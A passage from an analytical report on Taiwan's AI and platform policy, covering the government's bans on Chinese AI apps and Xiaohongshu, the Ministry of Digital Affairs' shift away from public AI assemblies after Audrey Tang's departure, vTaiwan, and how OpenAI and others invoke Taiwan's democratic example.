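| 19 December 2025 | Procedure for reviewing products | Article 11 of the amended Act | moda, with the cabinet's approval | Government agencies |
| 30 November 2026 | Xiaohongshu block extended indefinitely | An extension of the 2025 order | Interior ministry | Internet providers |

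### Chinese products in government offices

Under the cabinet's 2019 principles, the cybersecurity authority keeps a list of risky manufacturers and products, based partly on intelligence from other countries. A government body can't buy or use anything on the list unless it needs the product and has no alternative. It then has to give its reasons, get approval at several levels and limit the product's use to particular staff in a particular area.

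moda applied these principles to DeepSeek on 31 January 2025, eleven days after the company released its R1 model. The reasoning in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk* is short. DeepSeek is a Chinese product, so users' data might cross the border and leak. Three days later Premier Cho Jung-tai announced a ban for all government agencies and added other reasons, including censorship, biased training data and possible breaches of copyright, according to the Taipei Times. Public universities and research institutions could still use DeepSeek if they got approval. Private citizens and companies kept their access.

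Nobody consulted the public about this restriction, but the loss to democratic input was small because any employer decides what software its staff may use, and officials had other chatbots to choose from.

The amended Act turned the 2019 principles into law. Without special approval, government agencies may not download, install or use products that endanger national cybersecurity. The Taipei Times reported that the Act defines these as products from "enemy forces" or groups they control. In moda's outline of the cabinet's bill, the ban also covered officials' work devices and the internet access that agencies provide in public venues.

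This seems to be the only one of the restrictions on which the government consulted the public in any depth. The 2023 draft, which already included the ban on risky products, was open for comment on Join from 22 September to 20 November, and moda also held 16 briefings. By the end of November it had counted 1,778 participants and 691 comments, according to its slides from January 2024. That is about four times as many people as completed the March 2024 assembly on AI, though most of the participants presumably worked for the agencies and companies that would have to comply. The ministry alone decided what to do with the comments, so the consultation was L1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale.

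People had also argued publicly about the ban before the comment period opened. In August 2023 Lee Chung-hsien, an engineering professor at National Cheng Kung University, called on Audrey Tang to name China in the draft and explicitly ban Chinese hardware and software from government offices. Tang defended the ministry's wording, the Taipei Times reported. Lee seems to have got much of what he wanted, since the Act refers to "enemy forces" and the review procedure of December 2025 singles out mainland brands.

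That procedure is much more closed than the process that produced the Act. Only public bodies and regulators can submit a product for review. moda then considers how the product could affect national interests, the work of government or social stability. If the product is a mainland brand, moda can warn other agencies without a full review. In principle only government agencies receive these warnings, and reviewers must keep what they learn confidential. The public had from 17 to 24 November 2025 to comment on the draft, according to moda's reply to the comments. The ministry pointed out that the procedure mostly combined existing rules, which is a fair reason for a shorter consultation. But a week is very little time to study rules about confidential reviews.

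### The National Security Bureau's tests

On 16 November 2025 the National Security Bureau, Taiwan's main intelligence agency, warned the public about five Chinese AI apps: DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Baidu's Yiyan, Alibaba's Tongyi and Tencent's Yuanbao. Its inspectors had tested the security of the apps and the content they generated.

The security tests used a moda standard for mobile apps, with 15 indicators in five categories: collecting personal data, asking for excessive permissions, sending and sharing data, extracting information about the phone, and accessing biometric data. Tongyi failed 11 indicators, Doubao and Yuanbao 10 each, Yiyan nine and DeepSeek eight, according to the Taipei Times. DeepSeek had the fewest failures, although the government had banned it by name nine months earlier. Common faults included asking for the user's location, collecting screenshots and making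 people accept unreasonable privacy terms.

The Bureau also warned that the apps gave biased answers and spread "disinformation", according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025). The warning is plausible, because academic tests have found that Chinese models often give answers that favor Beijing's position on Taiwan. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) also found propaganda and censorship in DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen when it questioned them for *Controlling information in the age of AI*.

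But the Bureau doesn't seem to have published its full list of questions, the number of answers it collected or the script it used, although the script made a large difference in Ko's tests. It also doesn't seem to have run the same security tests on ChatGPT or Gemini. Many ordinary apps ask for a user's location, so it is hard to know whether failing eight of 15 indicators is unusually bad. Independent researchers could check this by testing the American apps against moda's standard.

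President Lai repeated the warning three days later and called the apps a potential threat to national security and democratic society, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan identifies Chinese AI cybersecurity threats* (2025). The deputy digital minister, Hou Yi-hsiu (Isabel Hou), confirmed that government agencies could not use any Chinese AI system. The ban on DeepSeek, at least, came long before the Bureau published any results, although News On AIR's *Taiwan Bans Chinese AI Systems in Government Over Security Risks* (2025) presents the government ban as a result of the Bureau's investigation.

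### The block on Xiaohongshu

On 4 December 2025 the interior ministry declared a fraud emergency and ordered internet providers to block Xiaohongshu for a year. The providers stopped translating the app's web addresses into the numbers that computers use to find each other, which is a fairly weak kind of block. Users could get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), and in the first days many could open the app without one, according to Asia News Network's *Nail designs, food reviews ‘not politically sensitive’*.

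The authorities linked the app to 1,706 fraud cases since 2024, with losses of NT$247.7 million. These figures probably do not show an emergency. Kuan-Wei Chen (2025), in *Taiwan’s Xiaohongshu Ban and the Trilemma of Platform Governance*, describes a sharp rise and gives total losses of NT$132.9 million, of which NT$114.77 million came in the first eleven months of 2025. But those two numbers add up to the authorities' total, so the NT$132.9 million was probably the loss for 2024 alone. If so, average monthly losses had fallen by about 6% before the block, from NT$11.1 million in 2024 to NT$10.4 million in 2025.

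Critics also asked why Taiwan hadn't blocked Facebook. Yinn-ching Lu and Shao-Kai Yang point out in Verfassungsblog's *Taiwan’s Xiaohongshu Ban and Freedom of Expression* (2026) that people reported 22,015 cases on Facebook in one month. Facebook has 17.3 million users in Taiwan, so its monthly rate per user is roughly 50 times Xiaohongshu's. The comparison is rough because a report to a government website may not involve a loss, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for Xiaohongshu to be the more dangerous app.

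The government answers that Facebook cooperates. The anti-fraud law requires large platforms to appoint a legal representative in Taiwan, so that police have someone to contact. 三立新聞網 reported in August 2026 that Liang Wen-chieh, deputy head of the Mainland Affairs Council, gave Xiaohongshu's failure to do this as the main reason for the block. This is a reasonable legal distinction, and it also explains why TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, is still available. Chen notes that TikTok has complied with the law.

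On 30 November 2026 the interior ministry made the block on Xiaohongshu indefinite. New Vision's *Taiwan blocks Chinese app Xiaohongshu indefinitely over fraud* (2026) reports that the ministry called the results "remarkable", with reported fraud cases down 77.2% and losses down from more than NT$125 million to about NT$35 million between the eleven months before the order and the eleven months after. Cases on a blocked app will fall as people stop using it, and the figures don't show how many criminals moved to other apps. Even if none did, the saving was about NT$30 (less than one US dollar) per former user.

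The ministry also justified the extension by saying the app had failed all 15 of its security indicators. Fraud was therefore not the only official reason by then, and may never have been. Two weeks earlier, 三立新聞網 reported that the government had still not published the conditions for lifting the block. The ministry has since listed what the company failed to do, which suggests what some of the conditions might be, but it hasn't promised to lift the block if the company meets them.

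### The case that restrictions protect debate

People can't deliberate well if many of the voices in a discussion are fake or if a hostile government influences what they read. In April 2026 the National Security Bureau warned that China was using AI for large-scale disinformation and deepfakes to influence Taiwanese elections, according to a summary in the OECD's *China's Use of AI for Espionage and Election Interference in Taiwan* (2026). Officials also worry about Xiaohongshu. Most of its content is about make-up, food and travel, but as Chen describes the concern, young people who spend years on it may gradually come to doubt that democracy is the better system.

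Data exposure is a separate danger. When an official pastes a draft contract into a Chinese chatbot, the contract goes to a company that Beijing can order to hand it over.

Supporters can also argue that a country under threat shouldn't have to wait for proof. Suppose a restriction imposes a burden *c* and prevents a serious leak or manipulation that would otherwise have probability *p* and do harm *L*. It is then worthwhile when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. For a government office, *c* is tiny because staff can use another chatbot. If a leak would do a thousand times as much harm as switching, a probability above one in a thousand justifies the ban. This is a convincing defence of the DeepSeek ban, even though moda published little evidence.

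The case for restriction is weaker for Xiaohongshu. Blocking it does much more harm, because three million people lose an app they like, and nobody has measured how much the app changes anyone's political views. Blocking Chinese apps also does nothing about deepfakes on Facebook, YouTube and Instagram, which Taiwanese people use far more.

### The case that they harm it

Lu and Yang accept that Chinese platforms can be dangerous but think the block on Xiaohongshu violates the constitution. Taiwan's constitutional case law protects the right to receive information as well as the right to speak. When the government restricts speech for another purpose, such as preventing fraud, it must still have a legitimate aim, use reasonable means and leave people other adequate ways to communicate. Lu and Yang argue that the block stops everyone from reading harmless posts, that one year was an arbitrary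 length, and that users have no real substitute. People in mainland China can't normally use Facebook or Instagram, so Xiaohongshu was one of the few places where they could talk with people in Taiwan.

Contact with ordinary mainlanders may help Taiwanese voters better judge Beijing's claims and their own government's, which matters in a country where people disagree about how to deal with the mainland. But Xiaohongshu is subject to Chinese censorship, so its users could discuss nail designs much more freely than Taiwan's status.

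Lu and Yang also said that the block might not reduce fraud because people could use VPNs. The sharp fall in cases since then suggests that the block deterred many users. Their proposal of a shorter suspension with clear conditions still looks better than what the ministry did. It is also closer to what participants in the March 2024 assembly wanted, which was to suspend AI systems only until they passed review. Xiaohongshu isn't an AI system of the kind they discussed, but that condition would have given its owners a way to restore access.

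Secrecy makes all these arguments harder to settle. Chen complains that the government hasn't detailed Xiaohongshu's violations or its own attempts to contact the company, which makes it hard to tell how much the app's Chinese origin mattered. Some secrecy is unavoidable because an intelligence agency can't reveal all its sources, but the dates of official letters to a social media company are hardly sensitive.

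The block also quickly became a party issue. Chiang Wan-an, the Kuomintang mayor of Taipei, accused the ruling party of copying the authoritarianism it claims to oppose. Beijing's spokesperson, Zhu Fenglian, called the block political manipulation with double standards, according to the Taiwan Security Monitor's *The DPP authorities’ crude ban on Xiaohongshu*. That complaint is hypocritical, since Beijing blocks Facebook, but it can still do damage in Taiwan because critics of the block who make the same point may seem to be repeating Beijing's line. A government with no majority in the legislature also has something to gain from presenting a disputed decision as national defence. That is a good reason to want someone else to check the decision, though it doesn't show that the motive was partisan.

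### Who reviewed the decisions

vTaiwan's known topics include none of the restrictions, and no alignment assembly asked about Chinese apps. The consultation on the Cyber Security Management Act is the only substantial use of Join for public debate on the restrictions.

The legislature did more, since it passed both the Act and the anti-fraud law that the interior ministry used. But it didn't vote on the block itself, and Lu and Yang doubt that a power to take "necessary measures" against fraud extends to closing a whole platform for a year. The emergency procedure also let the ministry act without a judge's permission. A court could still review the order afterwards, but none seems to have ruled on it. Xiaohongshu had not publicly opposed the order by January 2026, so its users had the most reason to sue.

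Chen's history of the block shows the clearest strain between security and public input. In 2022 the government proposed a general law on online platforms, modelled on the EU's. Many people thought it gave officials too much power over speech, and the bill failed. The government then regulated platforms through narrower laws instead, such as the one against fraud, a harm almost everyone opposes. Chen sees this partly as the practical choice of a small market with little power over foreign companies. But the public had rejected broad powers over platforms after open debate, and three years later the executive used a narrower law to impose a block that many of the same people would probably have opposed.

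### A Chinese model on a Taiwanese server

An ordinary private company in Taichung can legally download one of Alibaba's Qwen models, fine-tune it to answer customers' questions and run it on its own server. The amended Act covers only government agencies, critical infrastructure providers, state enterprises, certain foundations and bodies under government control.

The company runs into difficulty when it tries to sell its product to a city government, because the supplier is Taiwanese but the base model is Chinese. For products that aren't mainland brands, the review procedure refers to a list of materials. A model's parameters ought to count as a material, since they determine most of what the product writes, but parts lists come from manufacturing and officials could interpret the procedure either way.

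The Bureau's security findings mostly wouldn't apply. A file of parameters can't collect someone's location or screenshots by itself. Only the software around it can do that, and here the Taiwanese company writes that software. No data has to leave the company's premises, so moda's main reason for banning DeepSeek no longer applies.

Premier Cho's concerns about censorship and bias remain. Instructions like the ones Ko gave a Qwen model might be enough for a program that answers questions about parking fines. Relying on them would be riskier in a history lesson, where pupils will ask about things the instructions don't cover. The model might also behave badly in rare situations that testers didn't think to try.

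A rule that treated the operator and the base model separately would fit these risks better. Agencies could refuse any service that sends data to China, but use a locally run Chinese model for low-risk work if it passed published tests. But someone would have to repeat those tests for every new version, while a ban on all Chinese models is easy to follow. For government offices the ban is probably good enough, because they can use models built on Google's Gemma instead. Extending it to private developers and researchers would be a mistake. Researchers need access to Chinese models to measure bias in them, and those at public universities already need approval to use DeepSeek.

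### Keeping foreign accounts out of a consultation

Suppose moda used an open Polis poll to ask the public whether to lift the block on Xiaohongshu. Beijing would have strong reason to interfere, and a few dozen fake accounts can distort a small poll, so the organisers would need to check that each account belongs to a different person in Taiwan.

Asking for names and identity numbers would discourage some of the government's critics from taking part. Inviting a random sample, as in the March 2024 assembly, would exclude most outsiders but also most Taiwanese people.

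Participants in that assembly favoured a third option, a unique anonymous digital ID. One way to build it is as follows:

1. A government office gives each resident a signed digital credential linked to a secret number, which never leaves the person's phone.
2. When someone joins a poll, the phone calculates a pseudonym from the secret number and the name of the poll. It also produces a mathematical proof that the number belongs to a valid credential, without revealing which one.
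3. The same person always gets the same pseudonym in the same poll, so the software can reject a second account. A different poll produces a different pseudonym, so nobody can use the pseudonyms to connect a person's votes on different subjects.

The ministry is working on a digital credential wallet, according to 數位發展部's *第18次主管會議紀錄* (2025). It could hold an anonymous credential if its designers planned for one. People could still lend or sell their credentials, and those without a suitable phone would need another means of access. Critics of the government would also have to trust a system the government had set up. That may be difficult in Taiwan given the public's suspicion of official control over speech, which Chen traces to the authoritarian period.

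Identity checks cannot address influence on real voters. Officials who believe that Xiaohongshu gradually changes its users' political views have reason to discount the votes of the three million people most affected by the block. A randomly selected assembly would reduce this problem but not solve it. If users were as likely as anyone else to take part, an assembly of 447 people would include about 58 users, enough to explain what they had lost but too few to decide the result.

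## Digital democracy after the change of president in 2024

On 20 May 2024 Lai Ching-te succeeded Tsai Ing-wen as president, and Audrey Tang left the Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda). The Democratic Progressive Party kept the presidency but had lost its majority in the legislature that January, falling from the 61 seats it won in 2020 to 51. Since Tang left, moda doesn't appear to have held another public assembly on AI. It still funds some public participation, but this is now a much smaller part of its work.

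### Tang's successors

Tang had run moda since it opened in August 2022. Yen-nun Huang succeeded Tang and served until September 2025, and Lin Yi-jing has been minister since, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Ministers since 2022* (2025).

Huang promised to fight fraud, develop the digital economy and strengthen "digital resilience", roughly the ability of networks to keep working through disasters and attacks. Taiwan Today's *MODA Minister Huang unveils digital development strategy* (2024) reports that Huang also wanted more money for research and fighting cybercrime. Lin, previously Huang's deputy, named four priorities: the AI industry, cybersecurity, fraud and digital government. Lin's first step for the AI industry was to offer start-ups free computing time on graphics processors, the Taipei Times reported. Lin's new deputy, Isabel Hou, was a lawyer and AI policy expert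 from the Taiwan AI Academy, according to AmCham Taiwan's *“AI Action Cabinet 2.0” to Drive Reform Agenda* (2025).

Neither minister's stated priorities include public participation, but this alone proves little, because a new minister's list leaves out most of what a ministry does. *第11次主管會議紀錄* (2025), the Ministry of Digital Affairs' minutes of an April 2025 meeting, records Huang's instruction to keep discussing the AI Basic Act with representatives of industry, government, academia and research in order to build a social consensus. The instruction did not include randomly chosen members of the public, whom Tang's ministry had invited to discuss AI a year earlier.

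### What happened to the assemblies and the democracy department

In June 2026 the alignment assembly section of the Ministry of Digital Affairs website listed only two events, the AI futures workshops of 2023 and the information integrity assembly of March 2024. The ministry therefore appears to have held none in 2025 or the first half of 2026. Officials may have failed to update the page, but they would have had good reason to advertise a third assembly.

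They also omitted both events from the reviews of past work in moda's budget books for 2025 and 2026, which they wrote after Tang left. The 2026 review does include a calculator that estimates the carbon emissions of web pages. The new leadership doesn't seem to have counted the assemblies among the ministry's main results, though that doesn't necessarily mean anyone wanted to hide them.

Under Tang, moda had a Department of Democracy Network, whose duties included developing digital democracy (Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Department of Democracy Network*, 2022). Tang once said that moda had this department instead of one for international cooperation because the ministry wanted ties with people as well as governments, including people organising for journalism and accountability in autocracies.

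By April 2025 the department had become one for international cooperation after all. Its page, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *International Cooperation*, still refers to democracy networks and civic technology, so moda did not simply abolish the work. The ministry's stated aims changed similarly. In the 2025 budget book, moda planned to promote an international "digital democracy alliance", and in the 2026 book this became a "digital alliance". Lin still talks about democracy, but often to describe Taiwan's partners. In a December 2026 headline in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Press Releases*, Lin uses the language of democratic provenance, urging "democratic partners" to build trusted supply chains.

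### Where the money went

The figures below come from the Ministry of Digital Affairs' budget books for 2025 (*數位發展部主管 114 年度施政及預算重點說明*) and 2026 (*數位發展部主管 115 年度施政及預算重點說明*).

| NT$ million | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| moda and its two agencies | 7,101 | 5,077 | 10,405 |
| of which the digital industry agency | 3,556 | 2,216 | 5,935 |
| of which the cybersecurity agency | 752 | 753 | 1,516 |
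| Anti-fraud technology programme | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Programme for AI in industry | not yet begun | 320 | 416 |
| Civic technology | not listed separately | 24 | 28 |
| Presidential Hackathon (domestic contest) | 21 | 10 | 21 |
| Ideathon programme | 34 | 18 | 0 |

The 2026 figures may be what the cabinet proposed, not what the legislature passed. The doubling of the total also probably exaggerates the growth in spending, because a special national infrastructure budget ended in 2025 and some of its projects may have moved into moda's ordinary budget.

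The budget items most clearly devoted to participation are civic technology, the Hackathon and the Ideathon. Their combined funding fell from about NT$52 million in 2025 to NT$49 million in 2026 while the total budget doubled, so their share dropped from about 1% to less than 0.5%.

The civic technology money pays for programmers to build public services with local governments. *2024公民科技動能推升研討會* (張, 廖 and 劉, 2024), a report on a trip to a conference in Britain, presented these trials as a campaign pledge of President Lai's, although moda had set up the scheme in 2023. Teams built a booking system for child development clinics in Taoyuan and a calculator for the carbon emissions of meals in Taitung. According to minutes published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs, 32 teams applied in 2025, and the ministry matched some of them with four local governments. The scheme lets outsiders improve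 public services, but local governments propose the problems, and the teams don't decide any rules for AI.

The Ideathon had a closer link to deliberation, since one purpose of moda's 2023 workshops was to revise the Ideathon's rules. It drew 2,013 entries in its second year and more than 3,000 in its third, on AI and future society. The programme's planned budget then ran out, and the 2026 budget book lists no money under that heading for another round.

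Spending on provenance is harder to separate from other spending. The new training corpus probably falls under a data infrastructure programme that receives NT$53 million in 2026, only slightly more than the participation schemes combined. The ministry also plans to expand the shared computing available to AI companies but doesn't give a separate figure for it. Much of the industry agency's increase is for other things, such as cloud services, smart cities and digital models of towns. Subsidising a small shop's use of a foreign chatbot doesn't affect how the chatbot was made. The National Science and Technology Council pays for TAIDE from its own budget.

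Anti-fraud spending has also increased less than the ministers' speeches suggest. The main programme has received NT$300 million a year since 2024, so it began while Tang was minister. The cybersecurity agency's budget grew much faster, roughly doubling in 2026, and its staff rose from 165 to 176. The ministry's staff, not counting its agencies, fell from 284 to 283. The budget documents don't show how many of those staff work on participation.

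Officials kept building the corpus but stopped organising assemblies on AI. These budgets don't show that the government moved money from democratic input to democratic provenance as part of this shift. The assemblies have no separate budget line, so nobody can trace their funding.

### vTaiwan and Join today

vTaiwan now has five to seven active contributors and no direct government support, according to People Powered. Since 2024 the volunteers have held a series of "Social Issue Meetups", with an average of about 50 people at each. They usually start with a Polis poll, use language models to summarise the different camps, and bring the most disputed points to a meeting that people can join in person or online. Participants vote on whether the summaries describe their views accurately.

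The anti-fraud law of 2024 was one of the subjects. Peter Jia Wei Cui, who coordinates the programme, thought legislators had paid too little attention to human rights because the public was so worried about financial losses. In December 2024, five months after the law had passed, the group discussed how much power the government should have, so the discussion could only affect later amendments or enforcement.

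The volunteers then submitted a proposal through Join, and it got enough support to require an official response. They expected a follow-up meeting in October 2025. Cui said some DPP politicians were also interested in the discussion. Join still gives outsiders a way to reach officials, but one successful petition doesn't show whether people use the site more or less than they did in 2020. Neither does moda's budget, because the National Development Council runs Join.

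Cui also says that some of vTaiwan's feedback on AI appeared in the National Human Rights Commission's recommendations on the draft AI Basic Act. This would be a modest success, since the commission could only advise the people writing the law.

vTaiwan's use of AI shows one way in which provenance might help input. The volunteers use ChatGPT and Claude, and they found that AI tools worked less reliably in Traditional Chinese. Cui blames a lack of good training data, which is the problem that moda's corpus is meant to address. At one event, they asked an AI tool to remove offensive or emotional wording from people's comments. It replaced 車手, slang for someone who withdraws cash for a fraud gang, with a phrase meaning "basic labour of the fraud gangsters", which confused participants.

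The tool seems to have interpreted the slang correctly but replaced a common word with a phrase nobody uses. A model with better knowledge of Taiwan might have left the word alone, but since the problem was the choice of replacement, more Taiwanese text might not have been enough to prevent it. It would be simpler to instruct the tool to leave slang unchanged, or to let people keep their own words.

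### Why the ministry stopped holding assemblies

Tang's departure is the simplest explanation. The last assembly took place eight weeks before Tang left, and no law required the next minister to hold another. The work had depended heavily on a minister who believed in it, as vTaiwan had before Jaclyn Tsai left office.

vTaiwan was nearly inactive from 2018 to 2020, even though Tang was in the cabinet. The best results seem to have required a minister who was interested and had decisions to put to the public.

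The divided legislature explains less. It had already convened when moda held the March 2024 assembly, so the loss of the DPP's majority did not by itself prevent an assembly. But the opposition passed unusually deep cuts to the central government's budget in January 2025, and moda's total for that year was 29% lower than the year before. Chuang and Ke, in *Taiwan's digital economy on track for NT$1 trillion milestone*, reported that the cuts raised doubts about plans for the digital economy. The 2025 budget book has no money for overseas travel by the ministry itself, compared with NT$21 million in 2026. The legislature probably removed the travel money, since a ministry with a department for international cooperation is unlikely to have requested none.

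Budget cuts may have discouraged a new assembly in 2025, but they are a poor explanation for the lack of one in 2026. OpenAI's grant for the Recursive Public project was $100,000, or a little over NT$3 million, which is about 0.03% of moda's 2026 budget. A national assembly with a large random sample would probably cost more, but the ministry could easily afford it. The opposition also insisted on including civic groups in the national AI strategy committee, so it wasn't against every kind of public input.

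Volunteer fatigue is a reasonable explanation for vTaiwan's long decline, but not for what happened after 2024. In late 2019, vTaiwan's weekly meetings were already about as small as its current group of active contributors. The volunteers also use AI to save time on routine work, and moda didn't depend on them for its own assemblies.

Security concerns probably mattered more. Both of Tang's successors made protecting networks a high priority, and the government restricted several Chinese products in 2025. Ministers who think the country is under attack may not want to spend months consulting the public. But Tang's ministry faced the same threat from China and held an assembly on information integrity, so security concerns can also give officials a reason to consult the public.

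Some evidence supports a more optimistic view, that participation became routine and no longer needs special events. In 2024 moda held 13 briefings and seminars on its digital credential wallet, and it says it included the public's views in the design. It opened a test version in March 2025, and by late July 1,597 companies, organisations and individuals had asked for an account. The civic technology trials and the Hackathon also continue. In 2024 the Hackathon collected 370 "wishes" from citizens and 163 proposals from teams.

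But this routine participation is mostly about services, such as improving a digital wallet or suggesting better ways to care for the elderly. None of these schemes lets a cross-section of the public discuss how a language model should answer questions about Taiwan, or when the government should suspend an AI system. On such questions, moda seems to have gone back to consulting experts and organised groups.

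### Tang's work outside the ministry

Tang is now Taiwan's cyber ambassador at large and works on what Tang calls civic AI. At a public event in Taiwan in August 2026, Tang answered questions that the audience had submitted and voted on beforehand (Tang, 2026, *Platform Originals*). The subject was "reverse alignment", which the event's introduction describes as redesigning institutions and AI so that people can understand, question, change, repair and leave the systems they use.

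Tang proposed three kinds of safeguards. Developers should test models before release for irreversible harms, such as help with biological or cyber weapons. After release, people should be able to report other harms and check whether a new version has fixed them. Tang complained that companies can change a model without changing its version number, and that a repair for some users can make the model worse for others. Developers should also keep a complete record of how public feedback enters a model's written principles, and be able to prove they used the revised principles in the next round of training.

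The last demand is a good one, and Tang's own claim about TAIDE would be much stronger with such a record.

Tang is also developing these ideas at Oxford with Caroline Green. Their project, *6-Pack of Care*, proposes many small AI systems instead of one powerful system that governs everyone. A neighbourhood, school or union would own its system and could inspect it, correct it or switch it off. They call each system a Kami, after the Japanese word for a local spirit, and offer instructions for setting one up on a laptop.

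Their six principles come largely from care ethics, a branch of philosophy that starts from people's needs and relationships. The system should take into account what the people it affects see, make someone accountable, work in practice, let people challenge its results, reward cooperation and stay within limits. This kind of democratic input is much more local than a national assembly and doesn't require a national model.

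A school could own its system and still let one administrator make every decision. Tang and Green acknowledge that local scope is "a design choice, not proof of community control", and they don't claim to solve the problem of controlling the most advanced models. The Taiwanese case they recommend to newcomers is the government's response to scam advertisements, built around the March 2024 assembly. Their main example of Taiwan's national government consulting the public about AI is therefore from before Tang left moda.

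The project also includes a method for large public meetings, in which organisers collect questions and send every questioner a written reply. One published example covers 266 questions. vTaiwan participants often wanted that kind of response from the government, but a written answer from a speaker doesn't commit any ministry to act.

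## How Western AI companies and foundations cite Taiwan

Western AI companies have taken advice from Taiwan but seldom name it. OpenAI didn't mention Taiwan in its 2023 call for "democratic inputs" or in its 2025 offer of "democratic" infrastructure. Nor does Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's October 2023 account of training a model on principles from the American public. Praise for Taiwan comes mostly from academics, journalists and podcast hosts, and Audrey Tang is usually their interviewee or co-author, so it has fewer independent sources than the number of articles suggests.

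### Four uses of the same example

Some writers cite Taiwan as proof that very large groups can deliberate. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (20 June 2023), Landemore, Sorota and Tang called for a global assembly on AI and gave Taiwan's online consultations as evidence that the digital part would work. They wanted the United Nations to convene the assembly, but didn't discuss how Taiwan, which isn't a UN member, would take part.

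Others treat Taiwan as a model for public input to AI or for democratic reform more generally. TIME's 2023 profile of Tang described the alignment assemblies and cited the Uber consultation as an earlier example of the same approach. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig visited Tang that year to ask what lessons he should take back to the United States, according to a transcript from the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Tang answered by describing a trip to California, where the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) had hosted a talk for an audience that included people from leading AI labs.

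Taiwan also appears as both the front line against authoritarian uses of AI and a democratic model. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Interview with Your Undivided Attention podcast*, from early 2024, Aza Raskin asked why open societies are more vulnerable to generative AI than closed ones, and Tang began the answer with Taiwan's election that January. Raskin's co-host, Tristan Harris, called Taiwan the best living example of a democratic upgrade.

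American officials and chip companies cite Taiwan mainly as the place that makes the processors, which has nothing to do with public participation. A trade official who praises Taiwan's contribution to democratic AI may want more factories in Arizona and stricter export controls, which governments negotiate among themselves, while a researcher who uses the same words may want governments to put such decisions to the public.

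### What OpenAI meant by "democratic" in 2023 and 2025

Before June 2023, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and his colleague Arka Dhar asked Tang how Polis worked and where it failed. They are the first two authors listed on OpenAI's grant announcement.

Tang's advice, in the transcript from the Ministry of Digital Affairs, was mostly about power. Tang said that before seeing the results, the organisers should promise to answer the most widely supported statements, perhaps the top ten. If they broke that promise, people would think they were "running a survey for show". Tang also recommended an outside host, such as a consumer organisation, so that Anthropic and DeepMind could join. vTaiwan's founders had looked for neutral hosts because each main party tended to reject whatever method the other chose.

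OpenAI followed part of this advice, whether or not it got the idea from Tang. Outside teams ran the experiments, although OpenAI employees sat on the committee that chose them. The company didn't commit itself to answering the results. Two years later it used "democratic" for a very different kind of project:

| | Democratic Inputs to AI, May 2023 | OpenAI for Countries, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
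| Who takes part | At least 500 people for each of ten teams | National governments, with a goal of ten projects at first |
| What they help to decide | Rules for how assistants behave | Data centres, a localised ChatGPT and a start-up fund |
| Who pays | OpenAI's non-profit | OpenAI and the partner countries, which also invest in its wider Stargate project |
| What makes it democratic | Discussion and a transparent decision by a representative group | Users' freedom, limits on state control and free markets |
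| Place of public deliberation | The purpose of the programme, with non-binding results | Half a sentence about future collaboration |
| Place of Taiwan | Not named, though Polis is | Not named, though TSMC makes Nvidia's processors |

Nothing in OpenAI's 2025 offer required a partner government to consult its citizens.

The programme's first partner was the United Arab Emirates, whose people don't elect their government. OpenAI described the programme in *Introducing Stargate UAE* as "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships". "Democratic" can't describe the buyer's political system, so it has to describe the supplier, which is democratic provenance, or the conditions of use. Democratic conditions of use could mean more, but only if somebody checks that the buyer isn't using the system to increase its control over people.

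In June 2025 OpenAI extended its argument about competition with China to electricity, pointing out that China had approved ten new nuclear reactors in 2024 and that ten more were coming online in 2025. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) also identified a commercial motive, since OpenAI needs customers abroad if its huge investments are to pay off. The political argument may still be true, but this motive gives the company a reason to prefer a definition of "democratic" that a country can meet by becoming a customer.

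OpenAI continued to use the earlier meaning on a smaller scale. After the grants, it announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. An undated biography on the OpenAI Forum says the researcher Tyna Eloundou currently leads the team. The company's 2025 comparison of public views with its Model Spec is part of the same work. OpenAI now uses both meanings, and readers have to tell from context which one it intends.

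### Money and people

OpenAI's $100,000 grant to vTaiwan and Chatham House for Recursive Public is the clearest case of a Western AI company paying for Taiwanese deliberation. OpenAI suggested questions, offered the selected teams hands-on guidance and held a demonstration day for its own staff and researchers from other labs. It also required a public report and open-source code. The teams had 14 weeks between selection and the final report, which helps explain why Recursive Public never tested its second round of deliberation.

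The volunteers got an international audience in return. The OpenAI Forum's list of speakers for a demonstration day includes three people from Taiwan's civic technology community. Shu Yang Lin presented the project at a civic technology conference in June 2024, according to mySociety's *Learnings from Recursive Public* (2024).

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) worked with the American labs OpenAI and Anthropic. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) describes OpenAI's partnership with CIP on alignment assemblies, and CIP's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* presents the Anthropic experiment as a continuation of those assemblies. Neither mentions an amount of money. In the Anthropic experiment, CIP alone moderated the public's statements, and Anthropic's staff trained and tested the models. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital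 Affairs (moda) paid for its own assemblies, so Taiwanese taxpayers funded most of the work that others now cite as an example.

Taiwan also offered help to the West. In late 2023 Tang volunteered to have ministry staff try the AI Objectives Institute's software for mapping discussions and to contribute any improvements to the public code.

The people involved overlap heavily. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI thanked CIP's two founders, as well as Polis co-founder Colin Megill, political theorist Hélène Landemore and Aviv Ovadya, first author of the L0 to L5 scale. Anthropic thanked Megill and Tang in its own announcement. Landemore's 2023 article with Andrew Sorota disclosed that she advised OpenAI's grant programme and had support from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, and that Sorota worked there.

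Tang is now a senior research fellow at CIP. Tang's website, audreyt.pages.dev, also lists positions at the Mozilla Foundation, the Project Liberty Institute and the Ethereum Foundation. Tang worked on Project Liberty's bid for TikTok, according to jasmi.news' *Doing DOGE right*.

None of this shows that anyone paid for a favourable account, and small fields often look like this. But a citation from one member of the group to another isn't independent confirmation.

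### Three recurring claims

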